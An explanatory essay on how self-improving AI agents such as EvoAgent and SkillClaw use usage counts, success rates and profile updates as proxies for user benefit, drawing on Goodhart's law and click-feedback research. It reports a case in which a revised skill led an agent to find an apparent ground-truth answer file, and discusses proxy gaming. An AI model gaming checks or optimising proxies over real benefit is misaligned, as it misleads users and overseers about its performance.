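# Improving an AI system from its own use: usage counts, success rates and profile updates as stand-ins for what the user wants

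## What is improvement through use, and what stands in for a reward?

An AI system improves through use if what it keeps from earlier work helps it serve a person better after months than it did on the first day. Makers of AI assistants now advertise this. Nous Research promises that its *Hermes Agent*, an assistant that runs on a server the user chooses, "gets more capable the longer it runs". The promise is hard to check because nobody tells the assistant or its maker how much it helped.

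An exporter of garden furniture might use the same assistant every Monday to draft quotations for buyers abroad, answers about delivery times, and reminders to customers who haven't paid. The exporter reads, edits and sends the drafts. After half a year, the assistant's log could record how often it used its instructions for quotations, what share of drafts the exporter sent unchanged, how often the exporter asked for a second version, and how many lines changed each week in its description of the exporter. The log would not record whether a buyer in Hamburg accepted because of the letter or the price, or whether the exporter could have written the reminder faster alone.

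### Agent, skill, profile, memory

The assistant is an *agent*, a program in which a language model chooses actions one at a time, such as searching a price list or saving a file, and gets the result of each before choosing the next. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, so anything that carries over is stored in files outside it.

Some of those files are *skills*. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a type of task. In the open format Agent Skills, it is a folder with one text file that contains a name, a description and the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference material. The exporter's assistant might have one skill for quotations and another for payment reminders. The *user profile* is the description of the user that the agent reads at the start of a session. In this example, it records that the exporter sells garden furniture, mostly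 to Germany and the Netherlands, and prefers a formal tone. *Memory* holds particular facts and events from earlier sessions, such as a buyer's complaint in March about a late container. Profile, memory and skills together make up the *stored state*.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, a *reward* is a number the system receives after it acts. Training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. A chess program, for example, can get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a report on a foreign trade assistant, states that the assistant calculates no explicit numerical reward in practice and relies on usage counts and, where available, success rates.

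A reward should measure the *benefit*, which is how much the system actually helps the user get what they want, whether or not anyone observes it.

### Why not just ask the user?

Many products ask for *explicit feedback*, a rating that the user gives on request, by putting a thumbs-up button under each answer. Hardly anyone presses it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers exchanged about 36,000 turns with it and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. At that rate, if the exporter has ten exchanges with the assistant every Monday, he or she would give about three ratings a year.

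Nam and colleagues attribute the scarcity to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work. Interviews in *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. The study asked 16 users of conversational assistants what they did when an answer was bad. Mostly they retyped the request, started a new conversation, tried another assistant or finished the job by hand. Some found it hard to explain what was wrong, and several of the less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each reason is, but none is surprising, since rating an answer takes the user a moment and helps only with later answers, if at all.

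So developers turn to *implicit signals*, which are evidence about satisfaction from behaviour such as use, silence, repetition and edits. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort what users type after an answer into five kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, asking for something that was missing, and (rarely) praise. Sharma and colleagues count a typed correction as explicit feedback, while Liu and colleagues count it as implicit. Implicit seems the better label, since nobody asked the user for the correction.

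How often these signals appear depends heavily on what one counts. Nam and colleagues looked for tone and found a positive or negative one in about 8% of turns, about thirteen times the rate of thumbs ratings, with roughly seven negative turns for every positive one. Liu and colleagues counted every rephrasing and every request for missing material, and found feedback in more than half of the later user turns in longer conversations. The second figure is probably too high, because about two thirds of the 109 conversations they labelled came from a collection that earlier researchers had selected for containing feedback. In both studies complaints far outnumber praise. An exporter may close the window after sending a letter she likes or after giving up on it, so closing the window doesn't show whether she was satisfied.

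### From benefit to update

Several steps lie between the benefit and a change in the assistant, and the assistant has direct access only to the later ones. The table traces one quotation to the buyer in Hamburg through these steps.

| Link | In the example | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | The quotation helps to win the order on good terms. | The result may come months later and mix with the effects of price and luck, so that nobody can observe the letter's share in it. |
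| Perceived effectiveness | The exporter believes that the draft was good. | The exporter may like a fluent letter that contains a wrong delivery term. |
| Behaviour | The exporter sends the draft. | A hurried exporter may send a draft that seemed poor even at the time. |
| Log entry | The assistant records a success for the quotation skill. | The rule that assigns the label may count a repair by hand as a success. |
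| Update | The assistant keeps the skill and loads it more readily. | The assistant may credit the skill with what the exporter's price list achieved. |

*Perceived effectiveness* is how much the user believes the system helped, which can be more or less than it actually did. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has this problem, since a developer may be content with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one. Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to belief. One person interviewed by Sharma and colleagues described accepting a sub-optimal reply and fixing it manually because that was quicker than more prompting. In a log that records only whether the user asked again, this person would look the same as a satisfied user.

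Labelling the feedback also introduces errors. Nam and colleagues used a language model to score the tone of each message, and it often labelled pasted error messages as angry until they added a step to remove them. Its labels then matched those of human readers on 75% of a sample. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to sort turns into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback, and it got 55% right on their fully labelled conversations. Human annotators agreed with each other substantially on the same task, so a stronger model would probably do better. A better classifier would make the log a more accurate record of users' behaviour, but it couldn't recover a complaint that the exporter never typed.

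A log entry can be a weak signal of the benefit even when each link between them is fairly strong. Suppose, for illustration, that perceived effectiveness correlates with the benefit at 0.8, as does behaviour with perceived effectiveness and the log entry with behaviour. If the relations are linear and the errors at each step are independent, the log entry correlates with the benefit at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Real errors may not be independent.

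### Where an update goes

An assistant can keep what it learns from the log in the model's *weights* or in the stored state. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and determine how the model turns input into output. If the assistant instead adds "prefers short letters" to the profile, which is part of the stored state, the weights don't change. The same model writes shorter letters next Monday because it reads the updated profile first.

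*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 recent methods, including its own, by this distinction. Six write only to an external store of experience, skills or prompts, two change only the weights, and five do both. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses a finer division into model, memory, tools and workflow, but the coarser one is mostly enough for working out what a bad signal can damage.

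A lesson can also move from stored records into the model itself. The method of Yang and colleagues trains the model on stored records of successful attempts, which may come from a stronger model. It then tests the trained model without those records against the original model with them, on examples held back from training. It removes a skill's records from the store only if the trained model stays within a set margin of the original and also meets a minimum score. Otherwise, the agent continues to consult them.

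Where the system stores what it learns affects who feels a mistake and who can undo it. A wrong line in the exporter's profile takes effect at the next session and affects one person, who can open the file and delete it. A wrong lesson in the weights takes effect only after a training run. If the maker trains one model on the logs of many users, the lesson reaches all of them, and no one can remove it by deleting a line.

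### Proxies, pressure and Goodhart's law

Everything in the exporter's log is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the benefit. Designers use proxies because the outcomes they want are hard to measure. A proxy can work well for years, but it becomes less reliable when something starts to select for it.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system's behaviour is selected or adjusted to raise a proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) formalises this as keeping only the options whose proxy scores are in the top fraction α, and letting α shrink towards zero. Suppose the assistant tries two templates for payment reminders and keeps the one that the exporter edits less. Then α is one half and the pressure is mild. Under stronger pressure, the assistant might generate 200 templates and keep the one with the fewest edits. That template may be an excellent reminder, or it may be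 so short and vague that there is nothing to edit.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy, *M*, and what the designer values, *V*, in some reference set of cases does not imply that the policy with the highest expected *M* also has the highest expected *V*. The exporter's ordinary letters may well show that fewer edits go with better letters, but they include no examples of what 200 attempts at avoiding edits would produce. Depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed, the correlation can disappear or even turn negative among the top-scoring options.

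*Drift* is a growing gap between the proxy's value and the benefit to the user. If the quotation skill goes from three uses every Monday to nine, but the letters win no more orders and save no more time, the system has drifted, and its log records only the increase in use.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, a name that comes from British monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, took part in research which found a fairly stable relation between how much money people and firms wanted to hold and incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971, since it could use interest rates to control the money supply instead. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than the relation predicted, and the relation broke down within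 a couple of years of its discovery.

Critics blamed lax policy, while Goodhart's own explanation, in his 1997 memoir *Whither Now?*, gives much of the weight to the change of regime. Once free of the controls, banks competed so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money from a bank and depositing it again. The relation for a narrower measure of money held up well. Goodhart noticed that, across most developed countries in those years, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, which said that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it "for control purposes".

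The usual modern wording is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on a formulation by Keith Hoskin.

Neither version holds as a general law, because not every proxy turns harmful and stronger optimisation doesn't always make things worse, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out. The causes also differ from case to case. Goodhart's banks and borrowers changed their behaviour because they stood to gain money. The trade assistant can go wrong without any such motive, because a rule that favours unedited drafts will favour any draft the exporter leaves unedited, whatever the reason.

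A usage figure that a developer only looks at is a measure, but it starts to act as a target once decisions depend on it. For example, *Curator*, the maintenance routine in Nous Research's Hermes Agent, archives skills that the agent wrote for itself if they go unused for long enough.

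## How do usage counts and success rates steer a self-improving agent?

EvoAgent, the foreign trade assistant that Zhang and colleagues built at the Chinese company Focus Technology, stores two numbers with every skill. The *usage count* is the number of times the assistant has loaded the skill for a task. The *logged success rate* is the share of recorded attempts that a rule labelled successful. The EvoAgent paper gives a formula that uses both numbers to calculate a reward, but the released code makes far less use of them. EvoAgent is therefore a useful case for studying when a logged number changes an agent's behaviour and when it is only stored.

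### What happens to a request

Suppose the exporter asks EvoAgent for a quotation for forty teak benches. EvoAgent has up to three ways of finding a suitable skill and starts with the one that needs the least computation. Each skill has a list of trigger words, and EvoAgent picks the first skill with a trigger anywhere in the message. If "quotation" is a trigger, the quotation skill loads even when the exporter writes "no quotation today, just check the freight rate".

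If no trigger appears, the program turns the message and each skill's description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It picks the skill closest to the message if the cosine of the angle between their embeddings is at least 0.75. Otherwise, a language model reads the request and picks a skill or none. None of these steps uses the usage count or the success rate.

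When EvoAgent finds a matching skill, it copies the skill's instructions into the conversation and adds one to the usage count, unless the conversation already contains the skill. This happens before the model starts writing the quotation, so the count rises equally whether the letter wins the order or the exporter throws the draft away. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which retrieving a skill doesn't count as using it. The software around the agent logs each use separately and links it to the record of the task.

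Any learning happens afterwards, and in the current release only on demand. Running a memory-update command or handing the conversation to a reviewing agent starts a review. The reviewer reads the conversation and can write new facts directly into the profile and memory, but is instructed to record only explicit and reliable information. Suggestions based on patterns across several conversations need the user's confirmation first.

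The reviewer can only propose a new skill or a change to an existing one. The server checks the proposal and shows the user every file, and nothing changes until the user confirms. The server rejects an update if the skill has changed in the meantime, and it keeps one previous version so the user can go back. In an earlier release, only the front end enforced the confirmation, so a program that bypassed the user interface could presumably have written the skill directly.

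This protects the exporter from unapproved rewrites. But the exporter has to judge a proposed skill by reading it, before seeing any letter the assistant writes with it.

### The reward on paper

Zhang and colleagues describe the assistant formally as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For EvoAgent, the state consists of the conversation, the profile and memory, the skills, and how far the system has compressed the conversation to save space. Actions include choosing a skill, calling a tool, writing a message and updating the profile. The reward for a step is

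R = w₁ · Maturity(skill) + w₂ · Δprofile + w₃ · Δmemory

with equal weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The objective is to maximise the expected sum of these rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a constant factor per step.

*Maturity* is a grade based on the skill's usage count and success rate. Δprofile, the *profile update size*, measures how much the stored profile changed, and Δmemory does the same for memory. Zhang and colleagues include the update terms because they assume larger updates reflect a deeper understanding of the user. That assumption is doubtful, since replacing a correct line with a wrong one is also an update.

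None of the terms measures whether the buyer accepted, how much time the exporter saved, or even whether the exporter liked the draft. The formula also adds a skill's grade to the sum at every step, not just when the grade rises. An agent that maximised the sum would therefore have a reason to load a top-graded skill whenever it could, even if the task didn't call for one.

Equal weights don't determine how much each term matters, either. If the four maturity grades are scored from 0 to 3 and profile changes are measured in characters, adding one 80-character line to the profile earns 80 points, while a skill of the highest grade earns 3. With a different unit for profile changes, maturity could dominate instead.

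However, the running system never computes this sum, which Zhang and colleagues offer only as a theoretical formulation. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that the system pursues this objective implicitly, because frequent and successful use gives a skill higher priority in later matching. But the pseudocode matches skills by trigger words, similarity and the language model's choice, with no step that prioritizes skills by past use or success.

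### How to become an Expert

The maturity grades do exist in the software, as labels that the user sees:

| Label | Minimum usage count | Minimum success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | 0 | none |
| Growing | 1 | none |
| Established | 4 | 0.70 |
| Expert | 10 | 0.85 |

The released code starts each skill's success rate at 1.0 and never updates it, so every skill passes both success thresholds and becomes "Expert" after being loaded ten times, regardless of the results. If the exporter opens three separate conversations about quotations every Monday, the quotation skill becomes "Established" on the second Monday and "Expert" on the fourth, even if the exporter deletes every draft.

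Updating the success rate would help, though less than a threshold of 0.85 might suggest. With ten attempts, a skill needs nine successes to pass. A skill that succeeds 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine. Among 100 such skills, about 15 on average would qualify as Expert by luck after ten attempts each. Updating the rate also requires the system to tell a success from a failure, which is the harder problem when the task is writing a letter to a buyer.

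### Does EvoAgent make the answers better?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model gives better answers with EvoAgent than without it. A script generated 664 conversations inside the deployed system by combining product types, markets, buyer types and twelve trade scenarios, such as customs clearance and payment risk. The team drew 20 conversations at random and split them into 172 test cases. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on professionalism, accuracy, completeness, practicality and language quality.

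With EvoAgent, the mean score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose 28%, from 3.547 to 4.541. Professionalism rose most, from 2.703 to 4.762, while completeness fell slightly. Two other models scored lower with EvoAgent than without it, GPT-4.1 by about 13% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open-weights model, by about 15%.

The gain with GPT-5.2 is large, but the comparison favoured EvoAgent, which could draw on the earlier conversation, the profile, the memory and the skills, while the bare model received only the final question of each case. Some of the gain may come from knowing what the conversation was about, and no test removed only the skills to measure their contribution. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, find a similar problem elsewhere in the field, where reported improvements may come from stronger judges, better-constructed tasks or more computation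 rather than better skills.

Each model also judged its own answers. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so it isn't obvious which one this favours, but it means that different models' scores came from different judges. Each case ran once per condition, and Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The 172 cases come from only 20 conversations, so they provide less independent evidence than 172 separate conversations would. Newer scripts in the project's repository include a baseline with the same context and require a different model as judge, but the published scores don't come from these scripts.

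Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how performance changes as the profile, memory and skills build up over sessions, which is the biggest gap for a system that should improve with use. Their test compares results with and without EvoAgent, so it doesn't show whether the exporter gets better letters in month six than in month one, which is the improvement the formula was supposed to capture.

### Selection without a reward

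A logged number can steer an agent even when no reward is computed. A program may use the number to rank or delete skills, a user may trust a label based on it, a developer may use it to choose which version to release, or a model may imitate past episodes marked as successful.

Ranking is the most direct of these. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, describe an agent that gives each skill a *utility*, a running average of the scores on tasks for which the agent retrieved it. When a new task arrives, the agent ranks the skills in the matching category, together with general ones, by

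(1 − w) · relevance + w · utility

and loads the top few. Suppose w is 0.3, and one skill has relevance 0.80 and utility 0.50 while another has relevance 0.75 and utility 0.90. The totals are 0.71 and 0.795, so the less relevant skill wins on its record.

That may well be the right choice if the record is sound. In SELM's experiments the record has a firm basis, because the tasks come from benchmarks with automatic checks or reference answers, and the agent keeps a revised library only if it scores better on a separate set of tasks. An assistant that writes letters to buyers has no reference answer, so the same formula would have to rank its skills by a proxy such as the share of drafts left unedited.

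The formula also gives every skill that the agent retrieves for a task the task's full score, even if the skill contributed nothing. A skill collects new scores only when the agent retrieves it. If its first few tasks happen to be hard, its utility falls and the agent retrieves it less often, so it collects fewer new scores that could correct for the bad luck.

Ranking skills by usage count would be worse, because a count can only go up. Each time the agent loaded a skill, that skill would rise in the ranking and so be loaded more often, whereas a poor average can lower a skill's rank. Hu and colleagues cite earlier evaluations suggesting that frequency of use alone doesn't show how useful a skill is.

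Some systems still rank skills by popularity. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentSkillOS, a system designed to manage very large skill collections. AgentSkillOS ranks skills by how often people have installed them from an online marketplace. Only the top K, plus any that the user adds by hand, enter the category tree that the agent searches. The rest go into a dormant index, from which the system can still suggest a skill whose description resembles the task.

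This is a sensible way to make the collection searchable, since by February 2026 there were more than 280,000 public skills, many of unknown quality. But if K were 1,000, the tree would hold fewer than 0.4% of them. People also install a skill before they have tried it, so the count partly measures how appealing its name and description are. An author who wants a skill to enter the tree therefore has a reason to work on the description first, much as Goodhart's banks changed their behaviour when they could profit from doing so.

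Deletion is harsher than a low rank because a deleted skill gets no further chance to do well. SELM deletes a skill when its utility falls below a threshold or when down-votes from the model that manages the library outnumber up-votes, and it blocks the skill's name from returning. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against a fixed limit on the size of the library, since a full library would evict its lowest-ranked skill even with little evidence against it. Its method protects new skills until they have a record, then compares that record with the success rate on the same type of task without any such skill, because a 60% success rate is good if the agent manages 30% alone but bad if it manages 80%.

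In EvoAgent's current release, the usage count affects neither ranking nor deletion, and its clearest route to having any effect is through the label. An exporter who sees "Expert" beside the quotation skill may read its drafts less carefully and miss a wrong delivery term that they would have caught in the first week. If a later release recorded unedited drafts as successes, missing such errors would also raise the success rate. This is only a possibility, because Zhang and colleagues haven't tested how users respond to the labels.

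A developer can apply the same pressure by hand. Suppose the maker of the exporter's assistant runs an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares what they do, and releases the version whose skills load more often. A version with looser trigger words would probably win. Ten such releases would put considerable selection pressure on the assistant to load skills often, even though it has no reward function and the developer may never have thought of the usage count as a target.

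An agent can learn by imitating its past successes without a score, as long as a label marks which attempts succeeded. Zhou and colleagues describe several agents that reuse their successful episodes in later tasks. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, builds new skills from successful attempts, and Synapse stores successful attempts at operating a computer as examples for the model to follow. In a game, the program can usually check whether the agent made the pickaxe. But if an assistant's log marks every unedited letter as a success, the model will see mostly unedited letters and write more like them. *SkillsVote* (2026) controls which evidence from past tasks may update the library. Retraining a model on logged behaviour is also imitation, but it stores what was learned in the model's weights.

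### A new set of skills every morning

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines imitation with an automatic release decision. The team built the system at Alibaba for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and related assistants. It collects sessions from many users and records what the user asked, what the agent did and what each tool returned. It also records which skills the agent consulted, whether any tool call failed, and an automatic estimate of quality between 0 and 1.

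SkillClaw then groups the sessions by skill and gives each group to a language model that edits skills. The model uses the successful sessions to decide which parts of a skill to leave alone, and the failed ones to decide what to fix. It can revise the skill, write a new one or do nothing. Its instructions are to distinguish faults in the skill from the agent's mistakes and from unreliable outside services, and to leave the skill as it is when in doubt.

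Every session in a group used the skill, so the group can show where the skill fails but not whether the agent would have done better without it. The users and tasks also differ from session to session. Ma and colleagues are therefore too generous when they compare this grouping to a natural *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed.

Overnight, idle machines run the old and new versions of a skill on relevant tasks from that day. A model compares the results for success and stability, and if it rates the new version higher, all users get it the next morning without being asked. Published systems commonly leave users out of this decision. Zhou and colleagues tabulate the checks used by 16 methods for revising skills. Most of the methods rely on automatic checks such as held-out tasks, generated tests or a second model, and the table doesn't list user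 confirmation for any of them. EvoAgent's rule is unusual in this respect, although it would be hard to apply to a skill that thousands of people share.

According to Ma and colleagues, the nightly check ensures that the shared skills don't get worse over time, since the system accepts only improvements. That holds only if the check can tell an improvement from a lucky run, and their own results suggest that it sometimes can't. They simulated eight users over six days on WildClawBench, a benchmark of 60 computer tasks in six categories, and reported four of the categories. One model, Qwen3-Max, did the tasks, edited the skills and judged the edits. All four scores rose, but the log of nightly decisions shows that part of the rise followed nights on which no skill changed:

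| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Rise in points | Part of the rise after a night with no edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 | 0 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 11.82 | 4.55 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 | 0 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | 8.00 | 8.00 |

On the third night in search and the fourth in safety, the system had no new skill to try, so it retested the existing set. It got a higher score and recorded an acceptance, and the reported score rose the next day. In safety, the same set of skills scored 24% on day 4 and 32% on day 5, which accounts for the category's entire gain, though the edits accepted on the three previous nights may have been slow to take effect.

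Keeping the best score so far makes random variation look like progress. Suppose the skills never change and each day's score is drawn independently from a normal distribution centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of six daily scores will then average about 5 points above the true value. The same error can occur when the system compares two versions of a skill, and a useless or slightly harmful change then reaches every user.

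Some of the improvement is probably real. In a separate test with three requests that Ma and colleagues wrote to isolate common failures, the average score rose from 30.4% to 72.5% after one round of edits. The largest gain came on a task that required the agent to save a report. The score rose from 28.3% to 100% once the skill included details the agent had been missing, such as where to save the file and in what format. Details like these are easy to add to a skill, and anyone can check whether the file is in the right place.

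In a more worrying case study by Ma and colleagues, the agent had to write a program that detects objects in images, and its revised skill included an instruction to search nearby folders for useful files. One file it found was named "gt_boxes.json". In image recognition, "gt" usually stands for "ground truth", so this file may have contained the correct answers. Ma and colleagues present the search as a gain in robustness, but if the file did hold the answers, searching for such files would raise the agent's benchmark score without helping a user whose images have no answer key.

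## What does a count of uses measure?

A usage count is easy to record but hard to interpret. If an exporter's AI system loads a letter-writing skill forty times a month, the skill may be very helpful, or the exporter may write forty letters a month and get little help from it with any of them.

### High counts and low counts

At least six things can push a count up:

| Reason | In the exporter's log |
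| --- | --- |
| Value | The quotation skill fills in delivery terms that the exporter used to look up. |
| Frequent need | Buyers ask about delivery times every day, though the exporter could answer in one line without the skill. |
| Habit | The exporter still requests a weekly stock letter that no buyer reads. |
| No alternative | The assistant has one skill for payment reminders, and it is mediocre. |
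| Loose matching | The quotation skill loads whenever a message contains "quotation", even if the exporter wants to cancel one. |
| Failed attempts | The exporter opens a second conversation because the first letter was wrong. |

EvoAgent partly avoids the last problem by counting only one use per conversation. This doesn't help when users respond to a bad answer by starting a new conversation, as some of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees did.

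It helps to break the count into parts:

loads = relevant tasks × share of them on which the skill loads × loads per task + loads on other messages

Suppose two assistants each load the quotation skill twelve times in a month. The first writes twelve quotations, each on one attempt. The second writes four, needs two conversations for each, and loads the skill four more times for messages about something else. The counts are the same, but the first assistant does three times as much useful work.

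Even with a perfect matcher, the log would record only how many times a skill was used. The skill's total benefit is that number multiplied by the average benefit per use, measured against what the exporter would have managed without the skill. To estimate that average, the maker would need something like an experiment that randomly withholds the skill.

A low count is just as ambiguous. If the quotation skill loads 150 times a year and saves four minutes each time, it saves ten hours. A skill for contesting customs penalties might load once a year and save the exporter €6,000. A routine that archives idle skills, such as Curator in Hermes Agent, could remove the customs skill shortly before the exporter needs it.

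Other skills have low counts because their descriptions don't match the exporter's wording, so they never load. The exporter tried some others once and went back to working by hand. A skill's count can also fall because the skill works well. If it helps the exporter rewrite the payment terms and customers start paying on time, the exporter needs to send fewer reminders.

### Confidence instead of preference

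The same problem arose in recommender systems, which suggest films or products, long before agents had skills. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, describe a television recommender they built at AT&T. They had no ratings, only records of what people watched. They argue that a rating shows how much a viewer likes a show, while a viewing count shows how confident we can be that the viewer likes it at all. Someone may watch their favourite film once, but watch a series they merely quite like every week.

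Their method therefore turns each count into two numbers. Let r be the number of times a viewer has watched a show, with 0.7 for someone who stopped after 70% of it. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is

c = 1 + αr

where α sets how fast confidence grows. A value of 40 worked well in their experiments. A film seen once then gets a preference of 1 with confidence 41, and a series seen ten times gets a preference of 1 with confidence 401. A show the viewer never watched gets a preference of 0 with confidence 1.

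The system then gives every viewer and every show a short list of numbers, x for the viewer and y for the show, and predicts the preference by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It chooses the lists to minimise the sum of

c · (p − x·y)²

over all pairs of viewers and shows, plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small. A wrong prediction about the series costs almost ten times as much as an equally wrong one about the film. But the target is 1 for both, so the higher count never tells the system that the viewer likes the series more.

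The zeros get low confidence because a viewer may have missed a show for many reasons, such as disliking it, not knowing about it or not being at home. Hu, Koren and Volinsky still keep the zeros because without them the data would contain only signs of approval and would badly misrepresent people's tastes.

On this view, one use of the customs skill is weak evidence that the exporter values it, and a year without any use is even weaker evidence that they don't. That is a good reason not to archive a skill just because it is idle. The argument for trusting high counts is less convincing for agents than for television. Hu, Koren and Volinsky acknowledge that a viewer may be asleep, or may have stayed on the channel after the previous show, but usually the viewer at least picked the channel. In EvoAgent, the program picks the skill. If a loose trigger word loads the wrong skill a hundred times,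 those loads repeat one matching error and are hardly better evidence of what the exporter wants than a single load would be.

### Clicks as comparisons

A click on a search result looks like better evidence, because a person makes it after seeing several options. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tracked the eye movements of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked far more on the first. Google may simply have ranked the better result first, so the researchers swapped the top two for some students without telling them.

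The students still preferred the first position after the swap. In 36 cases, human judges rated the second result as more relevant than the first. The students clicked only the first result in ten of these cases, only the second in seven, and both or neither in the rest. Joachims and colleagues call this *trust bias*, meaning that users trust the search engine to put the best result first. Only five students with usable eye-tracking data saw swapped results, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the data from unswapped results suggest the same bias.

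Clicks also depend on the other results on the page. When the team reversed Google's whole ranking, students clicked on results that were less relevant on average. A click therefore shows at most that a result looked better than those the user had seen around it, and on a bad page it may still be a poor result.

Joachims and colleagues get around much of this by treating clicks as comparisons. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, they infer that the third looked more relevant than the second, but not that either was good. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the human judges 80.8% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The accuracy didn't change significantly when the team swapped or reversed the results. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and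 colleagues, 2007) later extended the approach to chains of reworded queries.

Most agents don't record anything comparable. EvoAgent never shows the exporter a second candidate, so the exporter can't skip the first. If the assistant offered three reminder templates and the exporter skipped two to pick the third, we would learn more about the templates from that one choice than from dozens of automatic loads.

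The absence of a click can also mislead. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather can read the forecast on the results page and leave satisfied. Search companies used to treat such a query as a failure because it was *abandoned*, meaning that the user neither clicked nor searched again. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, examined samples of abandoned Google queries from the United States, Japan and China. They estimated that the share a results page could have fully answered ranged from 19% for searches on computers in Japan to 55% for searches on phones in the United States.

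These figures are upper bounds, since the team judged what an ideal results page could answer and couldn't ask the users. When they checked Google's actual pages, the page clearly or possibly met the need in an average of 56% of these cases on computers and 70% on phones. Even so, a large minority of the apparent failures may have been successes. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiselava and colleagues, 2016) points out that such successes are a problem for most ways of measuring satisfaction, which rely on clicks and the time people spend on a page. An assistant has the same problem if it answers the exporter's question about a delivery date from memory. No skill loads and the exporter asks nothing further, so a log of skill use has no record of the exchange.

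### Worse results, more searches

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in an A/B test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, showed some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. These increases would have counted as a great success under two of Microsoft executives' top long-term goals for Bing, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, even though the search results were worse.

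People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements looked more relevant beside the poor results. Kohavi and colleagues expect such gains to be short-lived, because users who keep getting bad results eventually switch to a competitor. An experiment that lasts only a couple of weeks may end before this happens.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three factors:

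queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to compare versions in an A/B test, since the experimenter decides how many people see each one. Queries per session are ambiguous because a rise can mean that users are struggling and a fall can mean that they have given up. The team therefore wants this number to fall only as long as users still complete their tasks. Kohavi and colleagues instead recommend sessions per user as the key metric to increase, arguing that satisfied users come back more often.

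Suppose, using invented numbers, that each user of the working version has ten sessions a month with two queries per session, or 20 queries. Each user of the faulty version has nine sessions with 2.5 queries per session, or 22.5 queries. Someone who looked only at total queries would release the faulty version because the total is 12.5% higher, even though sessions per user are 10% lower.

A jump in a metric can also come from a real improvement. Kohavi's later book, also titled *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for ad titles that raised Bing's revenue by 12% and set off an automatic alert for suspiciously high revenue. The gain was real, and the main measures of user experience didn't get significantly worse. Because revenue rose in both cases, Bing couldn't have told the good change from the bad one by revenue alone.

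The maker of the exporter's assistant could split skill loads the same way, into users, sessions per user and loads per session. Sessions per user would be the best measure of the three, but probably a weaker signal than it was for Bing. A dissatisfied searcher can try another search engine in seconds, while the exporter has a year of price lists, customer notes and skills in the assistant and may keep returning every Monday because moving them would be a nuisance.

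### Two equal skills

So far, the count has not affected which skill the assistant chooses. But if the assistant favours skills with high counts, equally good skills can end up with very different counts.

Suppose the assistant has two such skills for payment reminders, A and B, and each starts with a count of one. For each reminder, the assistant picks a skill at random, with a probability equal to that skill's share of the total count, and then adds one to its count. A has a 1/2 chance of being picked first. If it is, its count is two out of a total of three, so it has a 2/3 chance of being picked next. The chance that A is picked both times is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The same is true of B, so the chance that each is picked once is also 1/3.

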